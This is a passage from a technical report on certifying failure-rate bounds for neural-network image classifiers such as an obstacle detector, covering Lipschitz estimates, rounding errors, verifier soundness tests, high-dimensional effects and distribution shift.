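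Suppose the margin has a slope of 2 almost everywhere in the ball and a slope of 10 in one millionth of it. A sample of 50,000 points has a 95% chance of missing the steep part, and the largest slope it finds is then 2. For a margin of 1.2, the estimated safe radius would be 0.6, while the true constant of 10 guarantees only 0.12. If the required radius is 0.3, the makers would clear an image that they should flag.

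Some sampling methods come with a bound on how often they may fail. Marzari and colleagues replace the intervals inside a linear relaxation with narrower ones from random samples, and give a confidence of at least 99% in the result. If each of 1,000 balls had a 1% chance of being wrongly cleared, an average of ten would be, compared with the 31 images that the makers flagged. The makers would have to add a large allowance for these errors to their count, as with randomized smoothing.

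Even the product of layer norms can be too small when a program computes it. Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that programs can only approximate spectral norms. Power iteration, a common method that Leino and colleagues use, approaches the norm from below. If it stops when each norm is 1% too low, the product for ten layers is almost 10% too low. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so it gives an overestimate, which is safe as long as the program also accounts for rounding.

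### Rounding

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation, to about seven significant digits in the usual 32-bit format. Rounding can make the scores of two inputs differ by a small fixed amount, however close the inputs are, so the network as it runs on a computer has no Lipschitz constant.

Murray tested whether rounding errors matter, using an earlier certifier formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. Murray first searched for certified images extremely close to a point where the output changes, and found 30 false certificates for each of three networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Murray then searched ordinary test images at these networks' standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found no false certificates. The margins were large enough to absorb rounding errors of normal size.

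In the last experiment, Murray altered the weights by adding a large constant in one layer and subtracting it in the next. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network for handwritten digits still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, an attack found an image within the radius that got a different output. The altered networks for clothing and for CIFAR-10 had 204 and 370 such images. A count of output changes based on these certificates would be at least 3.7 percentage points too low for the CIFAR-10 network.

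The remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the ball and require that much extra margin. Murray's certifier does this in milliseconds per image and rejects all the false certificates from these searches. It also rejects a few correct certificates, and more on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements of the network before deployment recover most of them.

Rounding can also mislead verifiers that follow the ball through the layers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested several of them on networks with a hidden trigger that works only because of how computers round. In the two hardest networks, the trigger depended on details that affect rounding, such as the order in which a computer adds numbers, and every verifier tested missed it.

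Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran seven general software verifiers on 912 problems of this kind. Most runs gave no answer, and 3% gave a wrong one. Of the 213 wrong answers, 203 were false alarms, which would only add flags. In the other ten, one tool declared faulty code safe.

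### The 2026 stress tests

Verifiers' error rates are hard to measure because nobody knows the correct answer for most networks. Troxell and colleagues therefore built 225 test problems in which the output should stay the same throughout the ball, and ran five leading verifiers on them with a limit of ten minutes each.

In 14 of the problems, for example, the network contains pairs of neurons whose inputs always add up to the same positive number, so at least one neuron in each pair is on, which keeps the correct class ahead. A verifier that treats the two neurons separately must allow for both being off, and it then cannot prove anything without splitting the problem into cases. PyRAT solved all 14 problems, and nnenum solved none.

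The table gives the results for all 225 problems. The last column is the total of all outcomes other than a proof, since each would count as a flag.

| Verifier | Proved | Wrongly reported a change of output | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported network | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 14% |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 | 16% |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 | 29% |
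| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 | 46% |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 | 55% |

The ideal count would be zero, so even the best verifier would have produced a worst-case rate of 14% for networks with no failures. Troxell and colleagues designed the problems to be difficult, so the rates for ordinary networks may be quite different. But they also ran the five verifiers on an existing set of 90 problems with networks trained on handwritten digits, and none solved more than 47 with a limit of six minutes.

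Many of the eight wrong reports arose from numerical tolerances. Some problems use a radius just below the exact distance to the nearest change of output, such as 99.9% of it, so a verifier that accepts tiny violations can report a change within that radius when there is none. The labels are also less certain than the title suggests. For 22 problems with polynomial networks, the team searched the ball for a change of output from 50 random starting points and found none, which doesn't prove that none exists.

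The output should never change in these 225 problems, so they cannot show whether a verifier would clear a ball that contains a bad input, which is the error that would invalidate the bound. Troxell and colleagues tested for this error separately, using radii slightly larger than the exact distance, and found a bug in a popular verifier. When a problem listed several ways the output could go wrong, the program checked them in turn but sometimes returned only the result of the last check. It could therefore find a change to one wrong class and still declare the ball safe. The developers have since fixed the bug. It would probably not have affected a count of one bad output, which needs only one check per ball, but it might have affected a count of all wrong outputs.

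Such errors have also turned up in the competition. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Marabou could declare some vision transformers safe when a bad input was expected, because an optimization program it relies on wrongly found that the problem had no solution. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the 2025 competition included SoundnessBench, a set of problems that each hide a known bad input. A verdict of "safe" on any of them therefore points to a bug.

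In 2026 the competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, so a tool would still gain on average from guesses that are right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers can usually detect a wrong "safe" verdict only if another tool finds a valid bad input. α,β-CROWN came first in both 2024 and 2026, which is good evidence that it solves many problems but weaker evidence that it never wrongly clears a ball.

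The makers of the detector can test the verifier by attacking every ball it has cleared. A single successful attack would show that the verifier is unsound, at least for their network, and they would have to discard the count because the same fault could affect other images. They can also require two independently written verifiers to clear each ball. This adds flags, but a ball is then falsely cleared only if both verifiers are wrong about the same image. Clearing a ball if either verifier clears it lowers the count, but a bug in either one is then enough to invalidate the bound.

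## Why a valid bound can be far too high

The 95% upper limit of 4.2% on the obstacle detector's failure rate can be correct even if the detector misses only 0.3% of real obstacles. Part of the excess is the allowance for sample size. The rest comes from the worst-case count, which uses the worst change to each image instead of the actual one, allows every image to change by the full distance ξ, and includes balls where the verifier could not rule out a failure.

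Let X be a camera image, Z its simulated partner and D the distance between them, which is at most ξ. Then

true rate = Pr[X is bad]

≤ Pr[a bad input lies within D of Z]

≤ Pr[a bad input lies within ξ of Z]

≤ Pr[the verifier cannot clear the ball of radius ξ around Z].

Suppose the makers had 1,000 pairs of images and could find the nearest bad input to each simulated one. The counts might be as follows:

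| What counts as a failure | Images | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| The detector fails on the camera image | 3 | |
| A bad input lies within the pair's own distance | 9 | 6 from assuming the worst direction |
| A bad input lies within ξ | 16 | 7 from moving every image the full distance |
| The verifier cannot clear the ball | 31 | 15 from the ball check |

A better verifier can remove only the last 15. To remove the 7, the makers need to know how far apart the pairs usually are, and to remove the 6 they need to know how a real camera changes an image.

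### Measuring the excess from the ball check

The excess from the ball check is the easiest to measure because it depends only on the classifier, the test images and the radius. The classifier's makers can run a Lipschitz check, a tighter verifier and an attack on the same images. The true count is at least the number of successful attacks and at most the number of images that a sound verifier flags.

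Suppose the Lipschitz check flags 120 images, the verifier flags 31 and the attack succeeds on 16. The true count is between 16 and 31, so the Lipschitz check overcounts by at least 89 and the verifier by at most 15.

Two Lipschitz calculations can also give very different results. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a constant of 13.58 on CIFAR-10, compared with 35.45 for an earlier method. For the same margin, the smaller constant certifies a radius 2.6 times as large. These methods also shape the network during training, so some of the improvement may come from the network rather than the calculation.

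Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, nearly closed the gap for 12 small networks that read handwritten digits. For each image, they sought the critical distance, the largest maximum-norm change that provably leaves the output correct. They ran a complete verifier at radii from a grid between 0.001 and 0.399, in steps of 0.002. In all but 61 of 2,301 cases, they placed the critical distance between two neighbouring grid radii.

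Reaching this precision took about three and a half hours of processor time per image, or about 3,500 hours for 1,000 test images. For larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, complete verification took too much computation to produce reliable distances.

### The bound at every radius

The exact worst-case rate at ξ is the share of test images whose nearest bad input is at most ξ away. This is the cumulative distribution function of those distances, so it rises fastest where many images have their nearest bad input at about the same distance.

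Bosman and colleagues plot this curve for wrong outputs of any kind, leaving out images that the network already gets wrong. Two of their networks, called net and relu_4_1024, had these worst-case rates on training images:

| Network | ξ = 0.012 | ξ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| net | 0% | 51% |
| relu_4_1024 | 7% | 34% |

The first network is better at the smaller radius and worse at the larger one, so a developer must choose ξ before ranking networks by this bound. If a network already misclassifies a share e of the images, and F(ξ) is the rate among the others, the full rate is e + (1 − e)F(ξ). With e = 2%, the 34% would become about 35%.

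Bosman and colleagues found that the distances for 11 of the 12 networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. The exception was net-256x4. If the pattern held generally, engineers could measure a few distances, fit a log-normal curve to them and read off the bound for any radius.

The evidence is too weak for that use. A statistical test on at most 100 images per network can miss a poor fit, especially among the few images closest to a bad input, which determine the bound at small radii. A log-normal curve through the two figures for relu_4_1024 puts about 0.01% of images within 0.001 of a wrong output, but a sample of 100 images with none that close would rule out only rates above about 3%. For most networks trained to resist attacks, which engineers would prefer when they need a low bound, the distances did not follow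 a log-normal distribution.

Distances measured on one network also poorly predict those on another. Bosman and colleagues compared how pairs of networks ranked the same test images by distance. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.39 across all pairs. The detector's makers would therefore have to measure the curve again after retraining.

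Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, argue that distance to the decision boundary describes a classifier's stability better than a Lipschitz constant does. A function that outputs class numbers jumps at the boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. If a gap separates the classes, the constant can be finite, but renumbering the classes from 0 and 1 to 0 and 1,000 makes it a thousand times larger without moving the boundary. Liu and Hansen's measure adds up the distance over all possible inputs. This total can be large even when some inputs have very small distances, and those inputs can keep a failure bound high. If 1% of test images lie very close to a bad input and the rest are far from any, the average distance is large, but the worst-case rate is at least 1% at almost any radius.

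### The effect of dimension

Even an exact ball check can give a bound thousands of times the true rate. The clearest case is a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each of an input's d numbers independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let Φ(t) be the probability that one such number is at most t. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then gives a lower limit on the worst-case rate:

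if the bad region has probability Φ(a), the inputs within ξ of it have probability at least Φ(a + ξ).

Distances are Euclidean. The two sides are equal when the bad region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so no other shape of the same probability gives a lower worst-case rate.

Suppose that P and Q are both this distribution and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, which makes a = −3.72. The worst-case rate is then at least:

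| ξ | Worst-case rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.33% |
| 2 | 4.3% |
| 3.72 | 50% |
| 5 | 90% |

These figures do not depend on the number of dimensions, but the distance between inputs does. Two random inputs are typically about √(2d) apart, which is about 40 for d = 784, the number of pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. A radius of 3.72 is less than a tenth of that, yet at least half of all inputs lie within that radius of a region that contains only one in 10,000. For d = 10,000, the same radius is less than 3% of the typical distance.

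Other shapes of bad region can be much worse. For example, a region containing every input more than 30.7 from the centre again has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 in 784 dimensions. But nearly all inputs are about 28 from the centre, so about 93% of inputs lie within 3.72 of this region.

Images do not follow a standard Gaussian distribution, but Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, extend the result to images from a generator. This is a function that turns a list of d Gaussian numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. They prove that if the generator has Lipschitz constant L and no class has more than half the probability, the share of images with a different output within distance η is at least

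1 − √(π/2) × e^(−η²/(2L²)).

For any classifier, this is 83% at η = 2L. Suppose L = 1 and images have the same typical length as latent vectors, about √d. Then the distance η = 2 is 7% of an image's length when d = 784 and 20% when d = 100.

### Whether images have few enough dimensions

Because of this dependence on d, a common reply is that real images may have the low intrinsic dimension discussed earlier. With d = 10, two random latent vectors are only about 4.5 apart, so a radius of 3.72 is no longer small and unsurprisingly reaches half of all latent vectors.

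Fawzi and colleagues tested the theory with generators that have 100 latent dimensions. For each dataset, they calculated the distance within which at least a quarter of images must have a different output, whatever the classifier. They then used an attack to estimate the corresponding distance for trained networks, once allowing only images that the generator can produce and once allowing any image. The results are shares of a typical image's length:

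| Dataset and network | Limit for any classifier | Generated images only | Any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet trained against attacks | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The reply is right that, with 100 dimensions, the theorem would allow a classifier whose nearest change of output is a tenth or a third of an image's length away. But the trained networks changed their output at distances at least ten times smaller, even when the attack could use only generated images. The attack may have missed closer changes, so the true distances could be even smaller.

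The last column matters most for the count, because a ball of radius ξ contains every image within that distance of its center, including images that no generator or camera would produce. For the ordinary Wide ResNet, allowing those images shortened the distance by a factor of about 30. The bound can therefore be high even when the number of real dimensions is small.

The network could in principle be more robust. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a classifier first replaces each input with the nearest generated image, the distance from a generated image to the nearest input classified differently is at least half the distance to the nearest generated image classified differently. Liu and Hansen prove that, for any classification task on a closed and bounded set of inputs, some network misclassifies only an arbitrarily small volume of inputs and has almost the same total distance to the decision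 boundary as the correct classification. Their theorem does not give a method for training such a network.

### Random changes and worst-case changes

In the Gaussian example, the 50% figure assumes that every input moves straight towards the bad region. If each input instead moved by 3.72 in a random direction in 784 dimensions, it would typically move only about 3.72/√784 = 0.13 towards or away from the bad region. With a flat boundary, the failure rate would then rise from 0.0100% to about 0.0113%.

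Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured the difference on real networks. They first used an attack to find a small change that altered the output. They then tried 2,000 random changes per image, of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that size in the Euclidean norm. The last three columns give the share of vulnerable images for which at least one random change caused an error:

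| Test images | Vulnerable to attack | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes at a time | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes at a time | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |

The first two rows are medians over pairs of classes. The chance that a single random change causes an error can be far lower than these figures, because an image is counted if just one of 2,000 attempts causes an error.

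Sutton and colleagues also prove that, near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary would allow at most about 0.02% of images to fail in 2,000 random attempts at ten times the attack's distance. The measured share was 41%, which suggests that real boundaries curve around the images, or that the attack often missed a much closer error. Random changes are therefore more harmful than the simple theory implies, but still far less harmful than attacks of the same size.

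Brau and colleagues note that random changes rarely produce the worst case unless they are large. But a new camera can change images systematically, for example by blurring every edge or tinting every image in the same way, and a network may be sensitive to exactly that change. The machine-parts detector described earlier had a miss rate about seventeen times as high on real images as on synthetic ones. The makers therefore need evidence that the real differences behave like random noise before they can replace the worst case with it.

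Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, study a relaxed requirement on the ball that accepts an input if at most a share κ of the points around it get a different output. They prove that the highest achievable accuracy rises with κ. Using this relaxed count to bound the failure rate requires a further assumption. If each camera image were equally likely to be anywhere in the ball around its simulated partner, the true failure rate would be at most the share of rejected balls plus κ. Without that assumption, every camera image might be one of the tolerated bad points. Even with it, the bound can't be lower than κ, so κ = 1% is too large to show that the failure rate meets a 0.5% target.

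### The bound on current benchmarks

The highest certified accuracies show how low the bound can go when developers design the network for it. Hu and colleagues report results for LipNeXt (2026) and for an earlier 1-Lipschitz network, BRONet (2025). Subtracting each accuracy from 100% gives the share of errors on unaltered images and the worst-case rate of wrong outputs:

| Network | Dataset | Euclidean radius | Errors on unaltered images | Worst-case rate |
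|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 7.3% | 18.3% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 7.3% | 31.4% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 7.3% | 44.2% |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 12.8% | 21.7% |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 12.8% | 45.5% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 0.14 | 43.0% | 58.8% |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 0.14 | 47.7% | 59.3% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1 | 59.0% | 77.6% |

All of these networks were trained on additional computer-generated images, except the LipNeXt models for ImageNet. The allowance for sample size would add about 0.6 percentage points to the first rate, since CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images.

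The radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 0.14 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.0025, about two thirds of one brightness level. A distance of 1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image also changes each number by about two thirds of a level. If a renderer were wrong by 0.1 in every number of a CIFAR-sized image, the distance between its image and the correct one would be 5.5, 13 times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table.

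Training a network to have a low bound can also make it commit more actual errors. The LipNeXt network trained for the smaller ImageNet radius misclassifies 43.0% of unaltered images, and the one trained for radius 1 misclassifies 59.0%. An ordinary ResNet50 in the experiments by Sutton and colleagues misclassified 29.2%.

Choosing the network with the lower bound can therefore mean choosing the less accurate one. At a radius of 0.42 on CIFAR-10, without additional training images, a network called AOL has a worst-case rate of 51.0%, compared with 56.7% for a LipNeXt network. But AOL gets 28.4% of the unaltered images wrong, compared with 15.0% for LipNeXt. If the images in use resembled the test images, AOL would make nearly twice as many mistakes as LipNeXt.

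### Whether overlap between classes sets a limit

Better networks may not bring these rates close to zero, because some images are ambiguous. For example, a photograph of an animal from behind could show a cat or a dog. The lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on such data is called the Bayes error.

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) argue that the ball makes this limit stricter. In effect, certification spreads each image's label over its whole ball, and the labels conflict where balls from different classes overlap. Zhang and Sun show that spreading the labels can raise the Bayes error but never lower it.

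The first test of the argument used artificial data from a known distribution, with two numbers per input. At a maximum-norm radius of 0.15, the spreading raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. No classifier could have a certified accuracy above 85.72%, and a trained network reached 84.24%.

For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the estimated ceiling on certified accuracy is 67.49%, and the best published method in 2023 reached 62.84%. That method's worst-case failure rate was therefore 37.2%, and the estimated minimum for any network is 32.5%. This minimum rises with the radius on every dataset tested.

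Yang and colleagues' measurements seem to contradict this. The smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes was about 27 times the radius of 2/255, so a classifier could give every point within that radius of a training image the image's recorded label, without conflicts. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression always lose information, and that when people relabelled CIFAR-10, more than a third of the images received uncertain labels.

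Uncertain labels show only that the Bayes error is above zero, which doesn't establish a floor of 32.5%. Zhang and Sun put the ordinary Bayes error for CIFAR-10 at about 5%, so most of the floor comes from the overlap they estimate between the balls. They estimate it by fitting a smooth distribution around the known images, which in 3,072 dimensions may create overlap that real images lack. The LipNeXt results don't settle whether the floor is correct either, because they use the Euclidean norm. A Euclidean ball needs a radius of 0.43 to contain the whole maximum-norm ball of radius 2/255, and at 0.42 LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8%, well below the estimated ceiling.

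For the obstacle detector, overlapping balls limit how low the bounds on missed obstacles and false alarms can both be. A detector that always outputs "obstacle" has a worst-case count of zero for missed obstacles, but it makes the car brake on every clear road. Suppose two foggy images, one with a faint obstacle and one without, are less than 2ξ apart. Their balls overlap, and whatever the detector outputs at a point in the overlap adds to either the count of missed obstacles or the count of false alarms. The more such pairs the test data contain, the less the makers can lower one bound without raising the other.

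## Differences between test and use that a ball does not capture

The bound on the obstacle detector's failure rate can also be too low if real images lie further than ξ from their simulated partners, if some have no partner, or if partners have different correct labels. Increasing ξ fixes only some of these problems, and usually means flagging almost every test image.

### Harmless changes that are large in pixels

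An obstacle in a 100 by 100 greyscale image might be 20 pixels wide, 40 pixels tall and darker than the road by 0.8. If it moves one pixel sideways, a column of 40 pixels changes on each side. The Euclidean distance between the two images is then 0.8 × √80 ≈ 7.2, although a person would hardly notice the movement. Brightening the whole original image by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10.

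| Change to the image | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle moves one pixel sideways | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| The whole image brightens by 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| A distant obstacle of 7 by 7 pixels disappears | 0.8 | 5.6 |

A Euclidean ball large enough to include either harmless change, the brightening or the one-pixel movement, also contains an image with a distant obstacle removed. "No obstacle" is the right output for that image, so the procedure would flag even a perfect detector. In the maximum norm, ξ = 0.1 is enough for the brightening, but the one-pixel movement needs ξ = 0.8, and a ball of that size also contains the image without the obstacle.

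Ordinary damage to photographs causes the same difficulty. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines 15 types of damage, from sensor noise to snow, at five levels of severity. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls such changes safe, because they preserve the correct label even when they are large in pixel norms. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) gives the average Euclidean distance between clean and damaged CIFAR-10 images, including these:

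| Corruption | Mildest level | Most severe level |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 |
| Elastic warping | 7.37 | 4.76 |

Robustness studies commonly use a Euclidean radius of 0.5 for this dataset, according to *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023). Only one of the 75 averages, the one for the mildest defocus blur, is below 0.5. The average for the mildest fog is nearly seven times 0.42, the radius at which LipNeXt's worst-case rate was already 44.2%. A larger ξ would make the bound valid again, but the bound would probably be close to 100%.

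Pixel distance is also a poor guide to difficulty. Fog and brightness changes are about equally large by this measure, but fog reduces accuracy much more. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* finds that LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal activations of a trained network, tracks error rates more closely than pixel distance does for every group of corruptions except noise. The coupling argument works for any distance, so the makers could use LPIPS balls if they had a sound verifier for them.

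Robustness in a small ball can still help with larger changes. Of the radii tested for Euclidean adversarial training, 0.1 gave the best average accuracy on the corruptions, even though nearly all of them move an image more than ten times that distance. But the training reduced accuracy under fog and contrast changes, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement on any particular type of corruption.

### Objects the simulator does not contain

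ImageNet-R is a test set of 30,000 paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. The renditions have no corresponding ordinary photographs, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes, so there are no natural pairs to measure distances between. A coupling can pair a painted dog with some photograph of a dog, but the two need not be close.

Training on worst-case changes within a ball did not improve accuracy on the renditions. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, a normally trained network classified 86.6% of ordinary photographs correctly but only 33.2% of the renditions. Networks trained with Euclidean or maximum-norm balls also scored 33.2% on them. On photographs repainted in artistic styles, training with a ball raised accuracy from 16.6% to about 18%, while training on repainted photographs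 raised it to 62.5%.

A change of country can also introduce new objects. Kaulen and colleagues describe a network that was trained on German traffic signs and misclassified 3.55% of German signs, 11.83% of Belgian signs and 18.50% of Chinese signs. These figures exclude the sign types missing from the German dataset (39 of the 62 Belgian types and 43 of the 58 Chinese types), for which the network has no correct output.

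The simulator cannot render some real obstacles, such as a fallen mattress. The detector's makers can add the share of such obstacles to η, but they can learn that share only from real driving. Increasing ξ instead would only pair the mattress with an unrelated scene.

### Situations that become more common

Suppose the 31 flagged images consist of 9 among 900 day images and 22 among 100 night images. The flagged share is then 1% by day and 22% at night. If night scenes make up 30% of real driving, the worst-case rate should be

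0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 22% = 7.3%,

more than twice the 3.1% from the simulator's mix. Computing a 97.5% limit for each group gives an overall bound of about 11%, compared with 4.2% before.

As in the earlier day-and-night example, the simulator produces too few night scenes to serve as partners. Weighting the groups corrects this and loosens the bound much less than using a ξ large enough to reach from night images to day images. The makers need only the share of night driving, which they can get from a clock without labelling any images. They must update it when the seasons change or the car goes on sale elsewhere. But weighting corrects only the differences they record. If wet roads are also more common in real night driving than in the simulator, the 22% may be too low.

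### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The count can allow for an attacker with limited power. If camera images lie within 0.3 of their simulated partners and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1, the altered images lie within 0.4 of those partners, and the makers can use that radius for the count.

A sticker on an obstacle can change the image by more than any such limit. It can turn a patch from black to white, which is a maximum-norm distance of 1. A ball of that radius contains every possible image. The makers could add the share of obstacles with stickers to η, but they can't predict that share from past driving because it depends on what attackers decide to do.

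An attacker may be able to raise the failure rate without altering any image, by making a scene that the detector gets wrong occur more often. If the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000, someone who finds out which one can place it in front of every car. Each image may still lie within ξ of a simulated one, but the failure rate rises to 100%. Unless the detector has no bad inputs, the only bound that holds against every such attacker is 100%.

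### When the correct label changes

Gokavarapu and colleagues give an example in which the error rate goes from 0% to 100% under an arbitrarily small shift. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their correct label is always 0, and the classifier outputs 0 for every input. In use, the inputs move by at most a tiny amount, but the correct label of every input is 1.

The worst-case count of wrong outputs is zero at every ξ, because every output in every ball is 0. The example violates the condition that paired inputs have the same correct label. This can happen without the inputs moving, and no radius can repair it. Gokavarapu and colleagues present the example as a case of uncontrolled sensitivity, but a constant classifier has a Lipschitz constant of zero. In a remark after the proof, they correctly identify the changed labels as a violated assumption.

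The classifier outputs 0 on every input before and after the change, so a bound on how often it does so would remain correct. Only the meaning of that output has changed. Similarly, if a regulator decided that cars must brake for hedgehogs, the detector's "no obstacle" would become a miss on some images where it used to be right. Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that unlabelled data from use cannot reveal such a change, so the makers need some labelled real images or a reason to believe that the labels are stable.

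### Replacing the ball with realistic changes

For changes that are harmless but large in pixels, the main remedy is the one already mentioned for camera movements, a smaller set that contains the expected changes and little else. Call this set S(z) for a test image z. The proof of the bound never used the shape of the ball. If a coupling puts each operational input X in the set S(Z) of its partner, except with probability η, then

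P(B) ≤ Pr[S(Z) contains a bad input] + η.

The simplest sets vary a physical quantity. For lighting, S(z) could contain z + b for every brightness change b between −0.1 and 0.1. The verifier then has one unknown instead of 10,000. A Euclidean ball that allows for these changes has radius 10, and with L = 2 an image needs a margin above 28 to pass. If the margin changes by at most 3 per unit of brightness, a margin above 0.3 is enough for the smaller set.

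For rotations and camera movements, verifiers may only be able to handle tiny ranges. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2025 verification competition reported by Kaulen and colleagues, uses camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of around 0.00025 degrees. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 94 of its 100 problems and found counterexamples to five. The benchmark also gives each pixel its own range, so the sets it tests still include images that no camera movement would produce.

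### Balls in latent space

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) handles changes that no simple formula describes, such as snow on a street sign. It uses a generative model, a network that learns a type of change from pairs of original and altered images. The model takes an image and a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and returns an altered image. S(z) contains every image the model can make from z using a code within δ of a centre, which another network computes for z.

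To check this set, they join the generator to the classifier and verify the two as one network whose unknown input is the code. Such generators usually end with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The verifier first applies linear relaxation to each sigmoid. If it finds a counterexample that the real network does not produce, it tightens the relaxation there and tries again.

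The team tested 100 correctly classified images per type of change, with a limit of 20 minutes each. These are some of the numbers certified:

| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

All the other images would count as flags. The rows are not directly comparable because the same δ can represent different amounts of change in different generators. In a separate test with slanted digits at δ = 0.1, training the classifier on the expected change raised the certified share from 62.4% to 86.6%.

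These proofs cover the generator's images, so they bound real failures only if the real images are among them. Under the theory that Wu and colleagues cite, if training succeeds well enough, then with high probability some code near the centre produces an image within a small distance β of the real one, but not necessarily the real image itself. The makers would therefore need a large enough δ and an extra pixel ball of radius β around every generated image, and would have to add the exceptions to η. Wu and colleagues verify the generated images without this extra ball, and they acknowledge that the theory's assumptions may fail in practice.

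The makers can test the generator on new pairs of simulated and real images by searching for a code within δ that reproduces the real image to within β. Finding one shows that the pair meets the condition. A search can miss a code that exists, but this can only make η look too large, so the number of failed searches gives an upper limit on η, as the measured pixel distances did.

### The competition's distribution-shift benchmark

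The verification competition uses a benchmark based on this work. The benchmark already appears in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), and it joins a generator of slanted digits to a digit classifier. The combined network has 792 inputs, of which 784 are the fixed pixels of the original digit and eight are the latent code. The verifier must prove that the classifier correctly labels every image the generator makes from codes in a given ball.

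In the 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues, the verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 72 problems, proving 65 and finding counterexamples for the other 7. NNV proved only 50, so it would flag 22 problems instead of 7.

The 65 proofs do not show that the generator slants digits as real writers do. A counterexample may not be a real failure of the classifier, because the generator could have distorted the digit beyond recognition. Wu and colleagues recommend that people examine both the learned changes and the counterexamples.

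### PROLIP

Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, use a generator of the kind that Fawzi and colleagues studied, which turns random normal numbers into images, to represent the whole input distribution. They want to prove that if two random images are at most r apart, the classifier's outputs differ by at most k times that distance, with probability at least 1 − ε. Their algorithm, PROLIP, analyses one box of latent codes at a time:

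1. Interval propagation through the generator gives a box containing every image that the codes can produce.
2. Limits on the classifier's slopes over that box give a local Lipschitz constant.
3. The diagonal of the image box gives the largest possible distance between two of the images.
4. The normal distribution gives the probability that two random codes both fall in the latent box.

Mangal and colleagues prove that, with at least the probability from step 4, two random images both come from the box and satisfy the bound set by the constant from step 2. Proving the full property requires combining many boxes, and the paper only sketches the search for them.

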